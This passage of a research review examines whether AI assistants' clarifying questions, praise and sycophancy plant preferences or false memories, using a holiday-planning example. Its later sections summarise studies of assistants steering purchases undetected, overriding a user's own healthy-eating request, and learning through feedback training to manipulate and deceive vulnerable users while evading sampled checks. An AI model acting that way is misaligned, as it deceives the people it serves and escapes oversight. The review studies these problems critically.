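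People may have checked less because the assistant had asked them questions, or because the plan suited them better. Where the assistant had asked about something, its recommendation followed the person's choice. Everywhere else, including in every recommendation for the group with no questions, it picked one of the two options at random. Zheng and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, but they think both played a part. People who answered the questions also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, which fits the first explanation, although they didn't trust the assistant more in general.

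The tasks were also invented, and nobody had to use the lock afterwards. People planning their own holiday would have more reason to read carefully, but they wouldn't usually have a list of their requirements beside the chat.

The study didn't test whether its questions planted the preferences they collected. Zheng and colleagues interpret the fall in requests for a different option, from 19% to 11%, as a sign that the questions had already dealt with people's preferences. That is probably right for people who knew what they wanted, but requests would also fall if people with no settled view picked an option and then stopped thinking about the other one. The tired user who says "beach" and gets a beach holiday might well ask for no changes. If they also read the plan more quickly, they have less chance to realise they would rather stay at home.

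### An interviewer that asks for reasons

An AI can change people's answers even when its instructions forbid leading questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) asked 2,243 Americans whether undocumented immigrants should have a legal way to stay if they meet certain requirements, and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. People answered on seven-point scales.

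One group answered only these questions. A second also explained each answer in reply to a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" A third discussed each subject with an AI interviewer after answering, and a fourth did so before. A fifth talked to the AI and didn't use the scales until the end of the survey. The AI's instructions were to ask up to three follow-up questions, one at a time, without leading people or "putting words in their mouths".

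People who talked to the AI before answering were 0.35 points more favourable to letting immigrants stay than people who had not yet talked to it (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). The shift is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The typical person who had talked to the AI was more favourable than about 57% of those who had not. Talking to the AI made no clear difference to answers about tariffs.

The experiment can't show which part of the interview moved people. The AI began by asking what they thought of allowing undocumented immigrants to stay under certain conditions, an open question that mentions only one policy. The AI was also instructed to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments, which may have made them think of some. Or people may have found it easier to put the reasons for letting immigrants stay into words, much as Wilson's students found it easier to say why they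 liked a humorous poster. After the interview, before asking for their answer, the survey also reminded people that they had now "thought it through".

The shift may also have come from reflection rather than from an opinion the AI planted. People talked through their reasons in the interview, so their answers afterward may have been closer to their considered views than the others' quick answers. Austin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to tell which answer is the "true" one.

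Interviews held after people had answered had a different effect. At the end of the survey, everyone answered the same two questions again. Compared with people who had not explained themselves at all, those who had talked to the AI were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer on immigration and 8 points more likely on tariffs. Their answers also moved slightly away from the middle of the scale, by 0.064 points for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs. The immigration shift is equivalent to one person in sixteen moving one step towards the nearer end of the scale.

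The fixed "why" question seems to have had much the same effect. People who answered it moved away from the middle by 0.057 points on immigration and 0.024 on tariffs, though both results could be chance. The small rise in extreme answers may therefore come mostly from giving reasons, whoever asks for them. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a summary from IDEA at The Ohio State University, the institute behind the study, describes the study as a working paper. It reports the rise after the AI interviews but not the similar figures for the fixed question, so readers could easily blame the AI for an effect that an ordinary survey question may produce almost as strongly.

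People wrote more than twice as many words to the AI as in reply to the fixed question, and gave more reasons. The AI broke its instructions in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two things in one question. Austin and colleagues flagged it for correcting people in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back in about 5%, and a closer look suggested that even these figures were too high. Outright argument is therefore unlikely to explain the shift on immigration.

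People hardly seemed to mind talking to the AI. It lowered their satisfaction by only 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, although the survey took about twice as long. Only four participants complained of bias or pushback, and the researchers found nothing in those interviews to support the complaints. Designers therefore can't rely on users to tell them when an assistant's questions are changing users' answers.

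### A chatbot that agrees with everything

The largest effects come from a memory experiment in which the AI was meant to mislead. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. One group was not questioned afterwards. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though they had arrived on foot.

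Fifty people answered the questions in an online form and fifty in a chat with a scripted chatbot. The last fifty talked to a chatbot that also commented on their answers and was based on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Everyone then took a memory test that included the five false details, and most took it again a week later.

| How people were questioned | False details reported soon afterwards | A week later |
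|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are shares of the five false details, not of people. On average, people who talked to the chatbot that commented reported 1.82 of the five soon afterwards, compared with 0.54 for people who had not been questioned. It would be wrong to say that the chatbot misled 36% of its users, although Chan and colleagues sometimes say this.

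The chat window itself made little difference, since the scripted chatbot and the form asked the same questions and their results soon afterwards were not significantly different. The generative chatbot's comments on people's answers did matter. When someone said yes to the question about the camera, it told them they were correct, repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car, added that the camera had probably filmed it, and praised their attention to detail. Praise from a human interviewer had a similar effect on the people who guessed where a character was bleeding.

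But besides agreeing with people, the chatbot was instructed to tell those who contradicted a false detail that their answer didn't fit the evidence, or what most people had said. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match the records and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported seeing one. The experiment combined praise, repetition, invented detail, disagreement and claims about other witnesses, most of which were also used in the McMartin interviews. It therefore can't show how much harm an assistant would do by only saying "Great choice!"

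Some of the false details may also not be false memories. People believed they were talking to a police chatbot, and some may have given the answers they thought were expected, as some probably did in the experiments by Wiechert and colleagues. But people questioned by the chatbot were about twice as confident in their false details as people who weren't questioned, and they were still more confident a week later. This suggests that some had come to believe the details, though people can also give confident answers just to comply.

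The first memory test probably caused the rise from 10.8% to 20.4% among people who went through no questioning. To find out whether people remembered a tattoo, Chan and colleagues had to ask about one, and a week later some people may have remembered the tattoo but forgotten that it came from the question. Researchers who measure planted preferences will have the same problem, because asking whether someone still wants the beach reminds them of the beach.

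People who were more interested in crime investigations accepted more of the false details, much as people interested in politics were more willing to give an opinion on a made-up law.

Later work by the same group concerns false statements more than leading questions. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot working small falsehoods into a conversation. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people formed false memories of an article they had read and became less confident about what it had said. The experiment tested only what people remembered straight away, and the article had no personal importance for them.

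A chatbot can also help witnesses. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had a chatbot ask mock witnesses a short series of questions about what they had seen, before a full interview with a person. This improved their memory in the later interview. So the damage in Chan and colleagues' experiment came from what the chatbot asked and how it replied, not from the use of a chatbot.

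### Saying yes to a summary

People may agree to an assistant's inaccurate summary of what they said, just as a tired witness may agree to a police officer's. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,800 Americans that shows how readily people do this. In one of the experiment's three groups, a chatbot sorted each person's free-text answer into a category and asked whether the category was right. For example, it might ask someone who had written about their job to confirm that they worked in sales.

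When the chatbot named a reason for people's view of the economy, 96% of people confirmed it. Three human coders later sorted a sample of the same kind of answers, and their majority verdict agreed with only 67% of the chatbot's categories. For people's preferred news source, the figures were 93% and 61%.

Coders' mistakes may explain some of the gap, since people know better than anyone else what they meant. Even when the question was about their own jobs, which they know well, people confirmed 92% of the chatbot's categories, while coders agreed with 78%. Coders' mistakes are less likely to explain the gap for "none of the above", which coders thought was right for between 10% and 40% of answers, depending on the question, but people chose less than 5% of the time. Barari and colleagues conclude that people tend to agree with whatever the chatbot suggests.

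They also found that people who rejected a category often picked a similar one, such as inflation in place of jobs. So the chatbot was seldom far off, and a current assistant would presumably make fewer mistakes, since the chatbot used an older model. But better summaries don't make a yes more informative. If people confirm good and bad summaries almost equally often, the October user's yes to "So, a week by the sea?" is weak evidence that they want one.

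### Following a chatbot's lead

All these people knew they were taking part in a study. To see what happens in ordinary use, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. The donors had requested their own data under European privacy law. The collection, InVivoGPT, holds about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026.

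In 57.1% of exchanges, ChatGPT did not try to steer the conversation. In 24.6% it tried and the user didn't follow, and in 18.3% the user did, so users followed about 43% of its attempts. The share of conversations in which users followed at least once rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% later.

These figures are less worrying than they sound, because Karnam and colleagues define steering very broadly. They count ChatGPT as steering whenever it ends a reply with a follow-up question or asks for more information, and the user as following if they take up the suggestion or supply the information. A user who answers "Which week in October?" with "the second" would count as following, and so would one who accepts an offer to plan a beach holiday they had never thought of. The study doesn't separate these cases, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT changed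 what users wanted.

The rise to almost 50% may be partly due to length, because conversations in which users followed a suggestion became longer after GPT-4o, and a long conversation has more chances to include at least one such exchange. A language model labelled the exchanges, and its labels for steering matched the researchers' in 75% of those they checked. All the participants were regular users with at least 100 conversations each.

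People followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT in 42.3% of conversations where they treated it as a companion, compared with 25.3% where they treated it as an adviser. Perhaps people who come for company have no plan for the conversation, much like the user with leave to use up and no idea what to do with it, so a suggestion rarely conflicts with what they want to do.

The study is better evidence of how often ChatGPT asks questions and makes suggestions than of how these affect people. ChatGPT ended more than two in five exchanges with a question or suggestion. If even a few of these lead people in a direction they wouldn't otherwise have taken, regular users will be influenced this way many times.

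### The missing experiment

None of this research answers the question raised by "Beach or city?" To answer it, researchers would have to give different people different wordings of an assistant's clarifying question, then measure what those people want. There seems to be no such experiment among papers published since June 2025, though an older or less visible one may exist.

Zheng and colleagues came close, but they varied whether the assistant asked questions, not how it asked them. Austin and colleagues varied whether and when an AI asked for reasons, but their participants were giving political opinions rather than telling an assistant what to do for them. Chan and colleagues compared ways of questioning, but the questions were about a video, and the researchers knew the right answers.

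Barari and colleagues come closer in one respect, because they gave some people a list of news sources and had others name their preferred source in their own words, then confirm the chatbot's interpretation. Across the survey's questions, answers that were common in one format tended to be common in the other. This is mildly reassuring, but the pattern can hold even when the list makes one answer much more popular. Most people also already know where they get their news, so the wording had less room to change their answers than it would for someone deciding how to spend an empty week in October.

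*If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar design that measured how clear the answers were. Before a meeting, clients described what they needed, either by choosing from options or in their own words, and with or without an AI. With the AI, answers chosen from options were clearer than those in the clients' own words. Clear answers help whoever has to do the work, but they can still misstate what the person wants, as "beach" would for the tired user.

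Other researchers ask people whether they liked the questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people took their own health question to two assistants, one designed to ask for more context. They then rated both on several measures, including helpfulness, the relevance of the questions and how well the assistant understood their goal. Researchers can use these ratings to tell whether the questions annoyed people or seemed pointless, but not whether a question planted an answer, because someone who has taken up the assistant's suggestion will probably feel that it understood their goal very well.

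## Can language models keep to non-leading questions?

Designers can tell an assistant in one line not to ask leading questions. Police forces gave their officers a similar instruction, but many who knew the rules kept breaking them. A language model might do better because it doesn't get tired and can keep its instructions in context. In the most direct tests, a model wrote very good open questions one at a time but did badly in conversation. Those tests used models that are now several generations old, and research on newer ones only partly answers the question.

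### One question at a time

Järvilehto and colleagues took 100 short excerpts from interviews in four cases of suspected child abuse. Each excerpt ended with something the child had said, and the task was to write the next question. Those given the task were 60 psychologists, 60 people with no background in psychology, and two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's open model Llama 2. The models got the same instructions as the people in one round and, in another, a version adapted to them that explained less and relied more on examples.

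| Who wrote the questions | Invitations | Directive questions | Option-posing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 5.4% | 59.3% | 31.4% |
| Other people | 4.7% | 54.5% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4, same instructions | 10.2% | 47.2% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4, adapted instructions | 67.8% | 28.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2, same instructions | 0.5% | 16.3% | 74.1% |
| Llama 2, adapted instructions | 18.0% | 73.6% | 4.9% |

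With the adapted instructions, GPT-4 did much better than the psychologists. With the same instructions as the psychologists, it used somewhat more invitations than they did and about as many option-posing questions. So the wording of the instructions mattered more than whether a person or GPT-4 was following them. But nobody tried rewriting the instructions to suit the psychologists, who also couldn't look back at them while working. The psychologists also hadn't trained specifically in interviewing children about abuse.

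The counting method may exaggerate the gap a little. Another version of GPT-4 sorted the questions, and the researchers then counted every question that began with a word like "can", "could" or "did" as option-posing. "Could you tell me more about John?" is therefore in the last column, while "Tell me more about John" is in the first. This distinction makes sense for children, who may answer "yes" to the polite version, but an adult planning a holiday would understand both as the same request.

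Järvilehto and colleagues also left suggestive questions out of the count, because recognising them often takes more context. A high share of invitations therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4 had stopped asking leading questions.

### Ten minutes with a simulated child

In Järvilehto and colleagues' other experiment, the interviewer had up to ten minutes to question an avatar, an on-screen child whose software chose each reply partly based on the type of question. Every avatar had nine correct details to give, always in the same order, and a poor question could draw out a false one. GPT-4 Turbo did 16 interviews in Japanese, with a researcher reading its questions aloud and typing in the replies. The researchers compared these with interviews by 64 people from earlier studies, some interviewing their first avatar and others their fourth, after getting feedback on their questions along the way.

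| Average per interview | Recommended questions | Other questions | Correct details | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.7 | 17.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Students, before feedback | 8.1 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Students, after feedback | 9.8 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Professionals, before feedback | 12.3 | 14.5 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Professionals, after feedback | 18.8 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 0.9 |

The professionals were clinical psychologists and police officers. After feedback, 71% of their questions were of a recommended type, compared with 33% of the model's. Before feedback, their share was 44%, and with so few interviews, the difference between 44% and 33% could be due to chance.

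The model's instructions included "Ask open-ended questions. Do not ever ask leading questions." Järvilehto and colleagues first tried long instructions with guidelines and interview protocols, but the model responded with long, complicated questions that often had several parts. A short list of rules worked much better with this model, though it still sometimes asked two things at once.

The model mainly struggled to stay on the subject. The avatars were reluctant to talk about abuse and often changed the topic, and the model went along with them. When one said that it loved anime, the model asked which anime it had been watching, and they were soon discussing the penguins in *Madagascar*. The model probably drew out so few wrong details because these digressions left it few chances to get a child to agree to a false accusation.

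The figures for questions are less exact than they look. Software classified the model's questions, while people classified those of the human interviewers. When people rechecked a fifth of the software's decisions, they agreed with 76.5%. The 17.7 in the "other" column is not a count of leading questions, because that column also includes questions that were merely too long or repeated. The model tended to repeat what the child had said before asking about it, which made its questions longer. The penguin example doesn't depend on the classification, since it appears in the transcripts.

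### Questions for real children

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, tested an even older model on 78 real children aged six to eight. Each child watched a short video of an adult and a child playing and taking photographs. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, then interviewed 40 of the children, with a researcher reading its questions aloud. Untrained university students interviewed the other 38. Both kinds of interviewer had instructions to try to always use open questions.

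Neither ChatGPT nor the students asked many open questions. Only one of ChatGPT's 435 questions was open in the way that "Tell me about his hat" is, while 29% were directive and 63% were closed. Of the students' questions, 3% were open and 58% were closed. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model was competent at following best practice. That seems generous, since about seven in ten of its questions were of kinds they don't recommend.

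The children gave ChatGPT an average of 8.5 different correct details and gave the students 7.5, a difference that may be due to chance. Both figures are about a tenth of what the video contained. ChatGPT asked 11 questions per child and the students asked 23, so it got about twice as much from each question. This doesn't show that its questions were better, because the first few questions about any event tend to bring out the most new details, and ChatGPT usually stopped soon after the child had told it something. The students also spent about 15% of their questions on repeats or unrelated matters. ChatGPT took almost nine seconds to ask its next question, compared with three and a half for the students, because someone had to type in each answer. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pause gave children time to think.

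Children gave about 1.6 correct details per recommended question and about 1.0 per question of any other kind, whoever was asking. They also gave slightly more false details when asked recommended questions, because they said more. About nine in ten details were correct for both kinds of question.

### Newer models

Better tests of current models might come from research on AI interviewers, programs that interview adults for market research or social science. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran five such programs on GPT-5.4 mini, a much newer model than those in the child studies. The programs interviewed 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, or using AI at work. Another model counted the leading questions, and it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

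Ivey and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether simulated participants could stand in for real ones, and found that they could for counting leading questions. The programs that asked simulated people more leading questions also asked real people more, with a correlation of 0.98. How often an assistant asks leading questions depends mostly on the assistant, so designers can measure it with simulated users. But simulated users are a poor test of whether those questions plant answers, so designers still need real people to find that out.

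The most common fault in the worst-rated interviews was repetition. "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question," one participant complained, adding that the answer was still no. A less certain participant might have changed their answer. Real participants who felt uncomfortable tended to wait until the survey afterwards to complain, whereas simulated participants told the interviewer.

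The evidence in *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) is more encouraging. Two AI interviewers, SparkMe and an earlier system called MimiTalk, questioned 70 workers about AI in their jobs. A language model then rated each question on whether it added new content, took something for granted or judged the person's answer. Obviously leading questions were rare, with only five getting the lowest rating. One of these, from SparkMe, opened with praise, "It's great to hear you've had positive experiences with several AI platforms", before asking how AI had affected the person's skills.

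Experts in qualitative research who read 20 of the transcripts, ten from each system, noticed subtler problems. They rated SparkMe well above MimiTalk for following up on what people said, but found some of its questions long and heavily framed. SparkMe also scored lower for keeping its own assumptions out of the interview, with 3.75 out of 5 against MimiTalk's 4.20. With so few interviews, that gap could be due to chance. But it may be real, because an interviewer that engages more with each answer could also have more opportunities to put its own slant on it.

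SparkMe chooses questions partly by generating possible continuations of the conversation. In a trial with a simulated legal worker, it generated one in which the worker said they used AI to stress-test their own assumptions. It then asked the worker how, if they thought of AI as a "stress test", they "intentionally" designed such sessions. The worker replied that they treated AI as "a deliberate stress test". Anugraha and colleagues present this as an example of planning bringing out a theme that the researchers had not listed in advance. But unless the worker had already used the phrase, SparkMe may have supplied the theme itself.

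Researchers now commonly tell AI interviewers not to lead. For interviews about migration, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) instructed the model to stay neutral and not steer people towards a preferred answer. But a model given such an instruction may still lead, as the AI interviews about immigration and tariffs showed. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues gave the same instruction to human interviewers and to a small language model, and randomly assigned 41 students to one or the other. The model asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from each student. The study measured how much the students wrote and how specific and relevant it was, but not whether the questions were leading. No published test seems to have compared how many leading questions a current model and trained human interviewers ask in the same interviews.

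### How a conversation narrows

A conversation can leave out what matters most even if every question follows sensibly from the last answer. Suppose the assistant asks the October user what they would like from the week, and they say "somewhere warm, I suppose". The assistant asks which warm places they have enjoyed, then whether they'd want to be near the sea, then whether they prefer a hotel or an apartment. By now the user will find it hard to say that they might rather stay at home. Each answer lets the assistant ask a more specific question, and specific questions are easier to write as a choice between options.

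Guven and colleagues illustrate their chat window with an exchange that includes a small example of a leading question. A participant says they first thought about the green transition at about 20, and the interviewer asks what "specific event or experience" at that age led them to it. The question sounds attentive, but the participant hadn't mentioned any event, and now has to come up with one or contradict the interviewer.

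Human interviewers also narrow their questions too soon, and Sun and colleagues say one reason is that they need particular facts. An assistant that has to book something has the same reason, because it needs a date, a place and a price.

This is a plausible explanation for why a model could write good single questions and still do badly in a conversation, but nobody has shown it directly. The model in the avatar interviews drifted from the subject, and the researchers didn't measure whether its questions became more closed as the interviews went on. Only one of the two experiments involved a conversation, but they also differed in language, instructions and coding. Adapted instructions alone raised GPT-4's share of invitations from 10% to 68%, so better instructions might also have helped in the avatar interviews.

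Järvilehto and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. Developers train models to respond helpfully to whatever a person says, while an investigator has to pursue a purpose even when the other person would rather talk about cartoons. Following the user's lead is often good for an assistant. If the October user mentions their mother, the assistant should drop the subject of hotels and ask about her. But it becomes a problem when the assistant just as readily follows an answer that its own question produced.

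### The habit of agreeing

Models also tend to tell people what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how phrasing affects this. It wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, turned each into statements with the same content, and gave both versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *Ask Don't Tell* reports almost no sycophancy in replies to questions, but scores 24 percentage points higher in replies to statements. Statements with "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than those with "I believe", which drew more than those with "the user believes".

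This is a problem for a model that interviews users, because the answers it receives are mostly first-person statements. "I'd like the beach" is much more like the messages that draw agreement than those that don't. The model is then likely to reply with something like "Great choice!", which breaks the rule against rewarding answers. Praise made witnesses surer of details they had only guessed. If it has the same effect on holiday preferences, the user may next say "I definitely want the beach", and a model that agrees more with people who sound certain will agree even more warmly.

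AISI didn't test this loop. It used single messages made up by researchers, which stated opinions rather than answering a model's questions. Agreeing with someone's taste also isn't a mistake in the way agreeing with a false belief is. But sycophancy was higher on hobbies and relationships than on medical subjects, so a model may be especially sycophantic in a chat about a week off. GPT-4o was also clearly more sycophantic than the two newer models, which suggests developers have made some progress.

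The word "we" may make models more sycophantic. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 21 ways of stating an opinion about a factual question. Models gave in most when the user presented the opinion as shared with the model, as in "we think". After a few friendly exchanges, a user may well write "so we're going for the beach, then", even if the idea came from the assistant.

Telling a model to stop agreeing is not very effective. AISI found that having the model turn the person's statement into a question before replying worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. In *SWAY* (2026), that instruction left some models unchanged and made others more sycophantic. Having them first consider both the user's assumption and its opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in most of them. An assistant could similarly ask itself "Does this person want a beach holiday?" before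 it replies to "beach". No model interviewed anyone in these tests, so we don't know whether this would make the assistant's next question more neutral.

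## Should an assistant help people form preferences or only record them?

An assistant can avoid every kind of leading question and still be little help to someone who doesn't understand what it is asking about. Saracay and colleagues give the example of someone buying hiking boots for the first time. The buyer can state their size, budget and preferred colour, but may not know that boots come in narrow and wide fittings, or that tread depth affects which ground they can safely walk on. "How deep should the tread be?" isn't a leading question, but a beginner can't answer it. An assistant that only recorded preferences would have to guess the tread depth.

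Saracay and colleagues conclude that assistants should show people examples and explain things as well as ask questions. But whoever picks the examples could steer the person, perhaps without meaning to.

### What a beginner needs before answering

Saracay and colleagues' model of a shopper, CoPref, borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature.

| Kind of feature | What the shopper needs first | Example |
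|---|---|---|
| Search | Only a question | Price, size |
| Experience | Some examples to react to | For many people, the neckline of a sweater |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

In the model, a shopper starts with preferences about only a few features. Each time the assistant brings up another feature in the right way, the shopper forms a preference about it. At the end, the shopper judges the products only by the features they have preferences about. Someone who never learned about treads can't use them to choose between two similar pairs of boots, even if the assistant has found the ideal pair.

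The 25 people in the sweater study behaved roughly as the model predicts. Most could state a preference after seeing the examples or explanation they asked for. Gender was the only feature for which everyone needed the same kind of help, so an assistant can't use one list of difficult questions for all its users.

Saracay and colleagues then built a test called CoShop from records of real people's clothes purchases and their film and book ratings. The test had 100 simulated shoppers for each type of product. The right answer for each shopper was the last item the real person behind that shopper had bought or rated highly. The assistant talked to the shopper for up to five turns, then searched a catalogue of more than 26,000 items and recommended five. The assistant succeeded if the shopper picked the right item.

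Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all of a shopper's preferences in advance, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to find them out in conversation. None of the five models tested got above 56% in conversation for any type of product. Having to ask was part of the problem, but so was having to teach. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with shoppers who could answer any question straight away and 27.7% of the time with shoppers who needed examples or explanations for some features, so the need for teaching roughly halved its success rate.

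The models asked many questions and showed examples, but hardly ever explained anything. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm what shoppers had already said. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of example items with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Newer models may well do better, but the gap between shoppers who can answer and shoppers who can't probably remains.

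### Did the examples reveal a taste or supply one?

The sweater study can't settle this, because Saracay and colleagues counted anything people typed after seeing examples as a preference they had formed. Participants could answer "I don't care", which makes the result more convincing, but some people give opinions on organisations that don't exist even when offered a "don't know" button. Participants also never had to buy or wear the sweater. The researchers would have had to show different people different sweaters to find out whether the pictures had supplied the answers.

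CoShop can't be used to answer this either, because its shoppers have a fixed target item and no choice of examples can steer them away from it. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable.

They also used what the real person had bought or rated, not what that person understood, to decide which features each simulated shopper needed help with. If the person chose a feature no more often than expected from the catalogue, the simulated shopper needed examples or an explanation. As a result, all 100 simulated readers needed an explanation before they could have a preference about a book's author. Some of the low scores may come from oddities like this.

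The boots example is still persuasive because a tread has a purpose. The beginner already wants not to slip, and an explanation of which boots will help is something they can check in a shop or with a friend who hikes. A neckline has no purpose beyond being liked, so there is nothing to check. It is therefore safer to explain how to reach a goal the person already has than to show them examples on a matter of taste. Even so, an assistant could easily say more about slippery rocks than about the weight of the boots, and so sway the choice.

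The study of *DimSteer*, the writing software with controls for style, has one advantage over the sweater study, which is that its 16 participants said what they wanted to change about a draft before they saw the controls. All of them agreed that the controls covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes. One had wanted a message to have "more seriousness" and recognised "Formality" as what they meant, so they seem to have found a name for something they already wanted. The controls saved participants effort but may not have brought them closer to what they wanted, since they were not reliably more likely to say that the text matched what they had in mind than when they typed their own instructions.

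### When the assistant has a favourite

So far, the assistant has only been trying to find what suits the person. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, work out mathematically what an assistant should ask if it gains more from some choices than from others. In their model, each question divides the options into groups. The user knows only how much they would like the options in each group on average, and picks the group with the highest average. The assistant then divides that group, and so on until one option is left.

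Suppose the October user would rate a week at home 9 out of 10, a beach hotel 5, a city break 3 and a coach tour 2, but neither they nor the assistant knows this. If the assistant first asks "The beach hotel, or something else?", the user compares 5 with about 4.7, the average of the other three, and chooses the beach hotel. If it starts with the city break, the user compares 3 with about 5.3 and says no. When it then offers the beach hotel, the user compares 5 with 5.5, the average of home and the coach tour, turns that down too, and ends up choosing the week at home.

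The user answers sensibly each time, but one order leads to a week they would rate 5 and the other to a week they would rate 9. Banchio and colleagues also prove that users in this model never regret an earlier answer. The user who took the beach hotel found it better than they had expected the other options to be, and never learned how good a week at home would have been. A company that asked this user whether they were happy with the conversation would not discover the problem.

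The assistant can never get a user to take something worse than the average of all the options, which is 4.75 here, so it can't sell this user the city break or the coach tour. But this limit disappears if the assistant can leave out options the user knows nothing about, and its best strategy is then to show only the option that pays it most. "Beach or city?" already leaves out the week at home. If the user can see that the hidden options are better and will leave to get them, hiding them no longer benefits the assistant. People who know about the alternatives are harder to steer, which is a reason to help them form preferences.

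Since the assistant doesn't know the user's tastes, any fixed order of offers can work out badly for it, as when it began with the city break and lost the chance to sell the beach. Banchio and colleagues show that it should choose its first offer partly at random. With n options, it can then guarantee itself on average at least 1/(n − 1) of what it would earn if it knew the user's tastes, or a third with four options. In his opinion piece for Bocconi University, Banchio uses this result to question calls for full transparency, arguing that a predictable algorithm is fragile. But the guarantee protects the assistant's gains, not the user's, so an algorithm that is fragile in this sense might suit users very well.

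The assistant's gains could stand for money or for a public aim, such as showing people a wider range of news sources. The model is only theory, and real users don't know the exact average value of "something else". But there is some experimental evidence of steering. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), people talked to a shopping assistant that subtly favoured one of two products, and it could steer their imaginary purchases without their noticing.

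### Pleasing people by changing them

An assistant that earns no commission can still have an incentive to change what people want if its developers train it to satisfy them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) imagines a user called Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing people's worries about health satisfies them more than encouraging good habits, so it supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

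The problem comes from scoring each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment:

Total score = satisfaction now, by today's preferences + satisfaction next time, by the preferences they have then + ...

In another of their examples, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first, which scores −100. Once he believes the theories, he enjoys them, and each further one scores +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, converting him scores higher from the third step, when the total reaches 100. Similarly, someone who has come to love beach hotels may be easier for a travel assistant to please than someone who wants a quiet week and a visit to their mother.

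An assistant that only records preferences would more or less keep to what the person wanted at the start, and Carroll and colleagues show that this can go wrong too. If someone starts out with unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot that followed his first preferences would encourage those patterns, even when he was about to question them himself. Keeping to first preferences can also push people into changing. Another of their characters, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

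Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, including the ones a person has at the end and the ones they would have had without the assistant. All eight either reward influence that people may not want or are so cautious that the assistant can often do nothing. One of the cautious ones allows the assistant to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as having no assistant, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The tired user's beach holiday would fail this test, because it would be worse than having no assistant when judged by their earlier wish to stay at home. The user with leave to use up had no earlier wish to override, so their holiday might pass.

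*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested whether training can produce this behaviour. The study trained language models to win approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

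Real users show signs of a similar problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that people might form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. Severe cases of even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some people who sent messages that Claude had written for them later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me", much as someone might disown a planted preference.

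Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and they point out that people may simply like to defer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users, but finds limited evidence on how much this will increase manipulation. Still, these findings are a good reason not to judge an assistant's help by how much people liked it.

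### Two practices from health care

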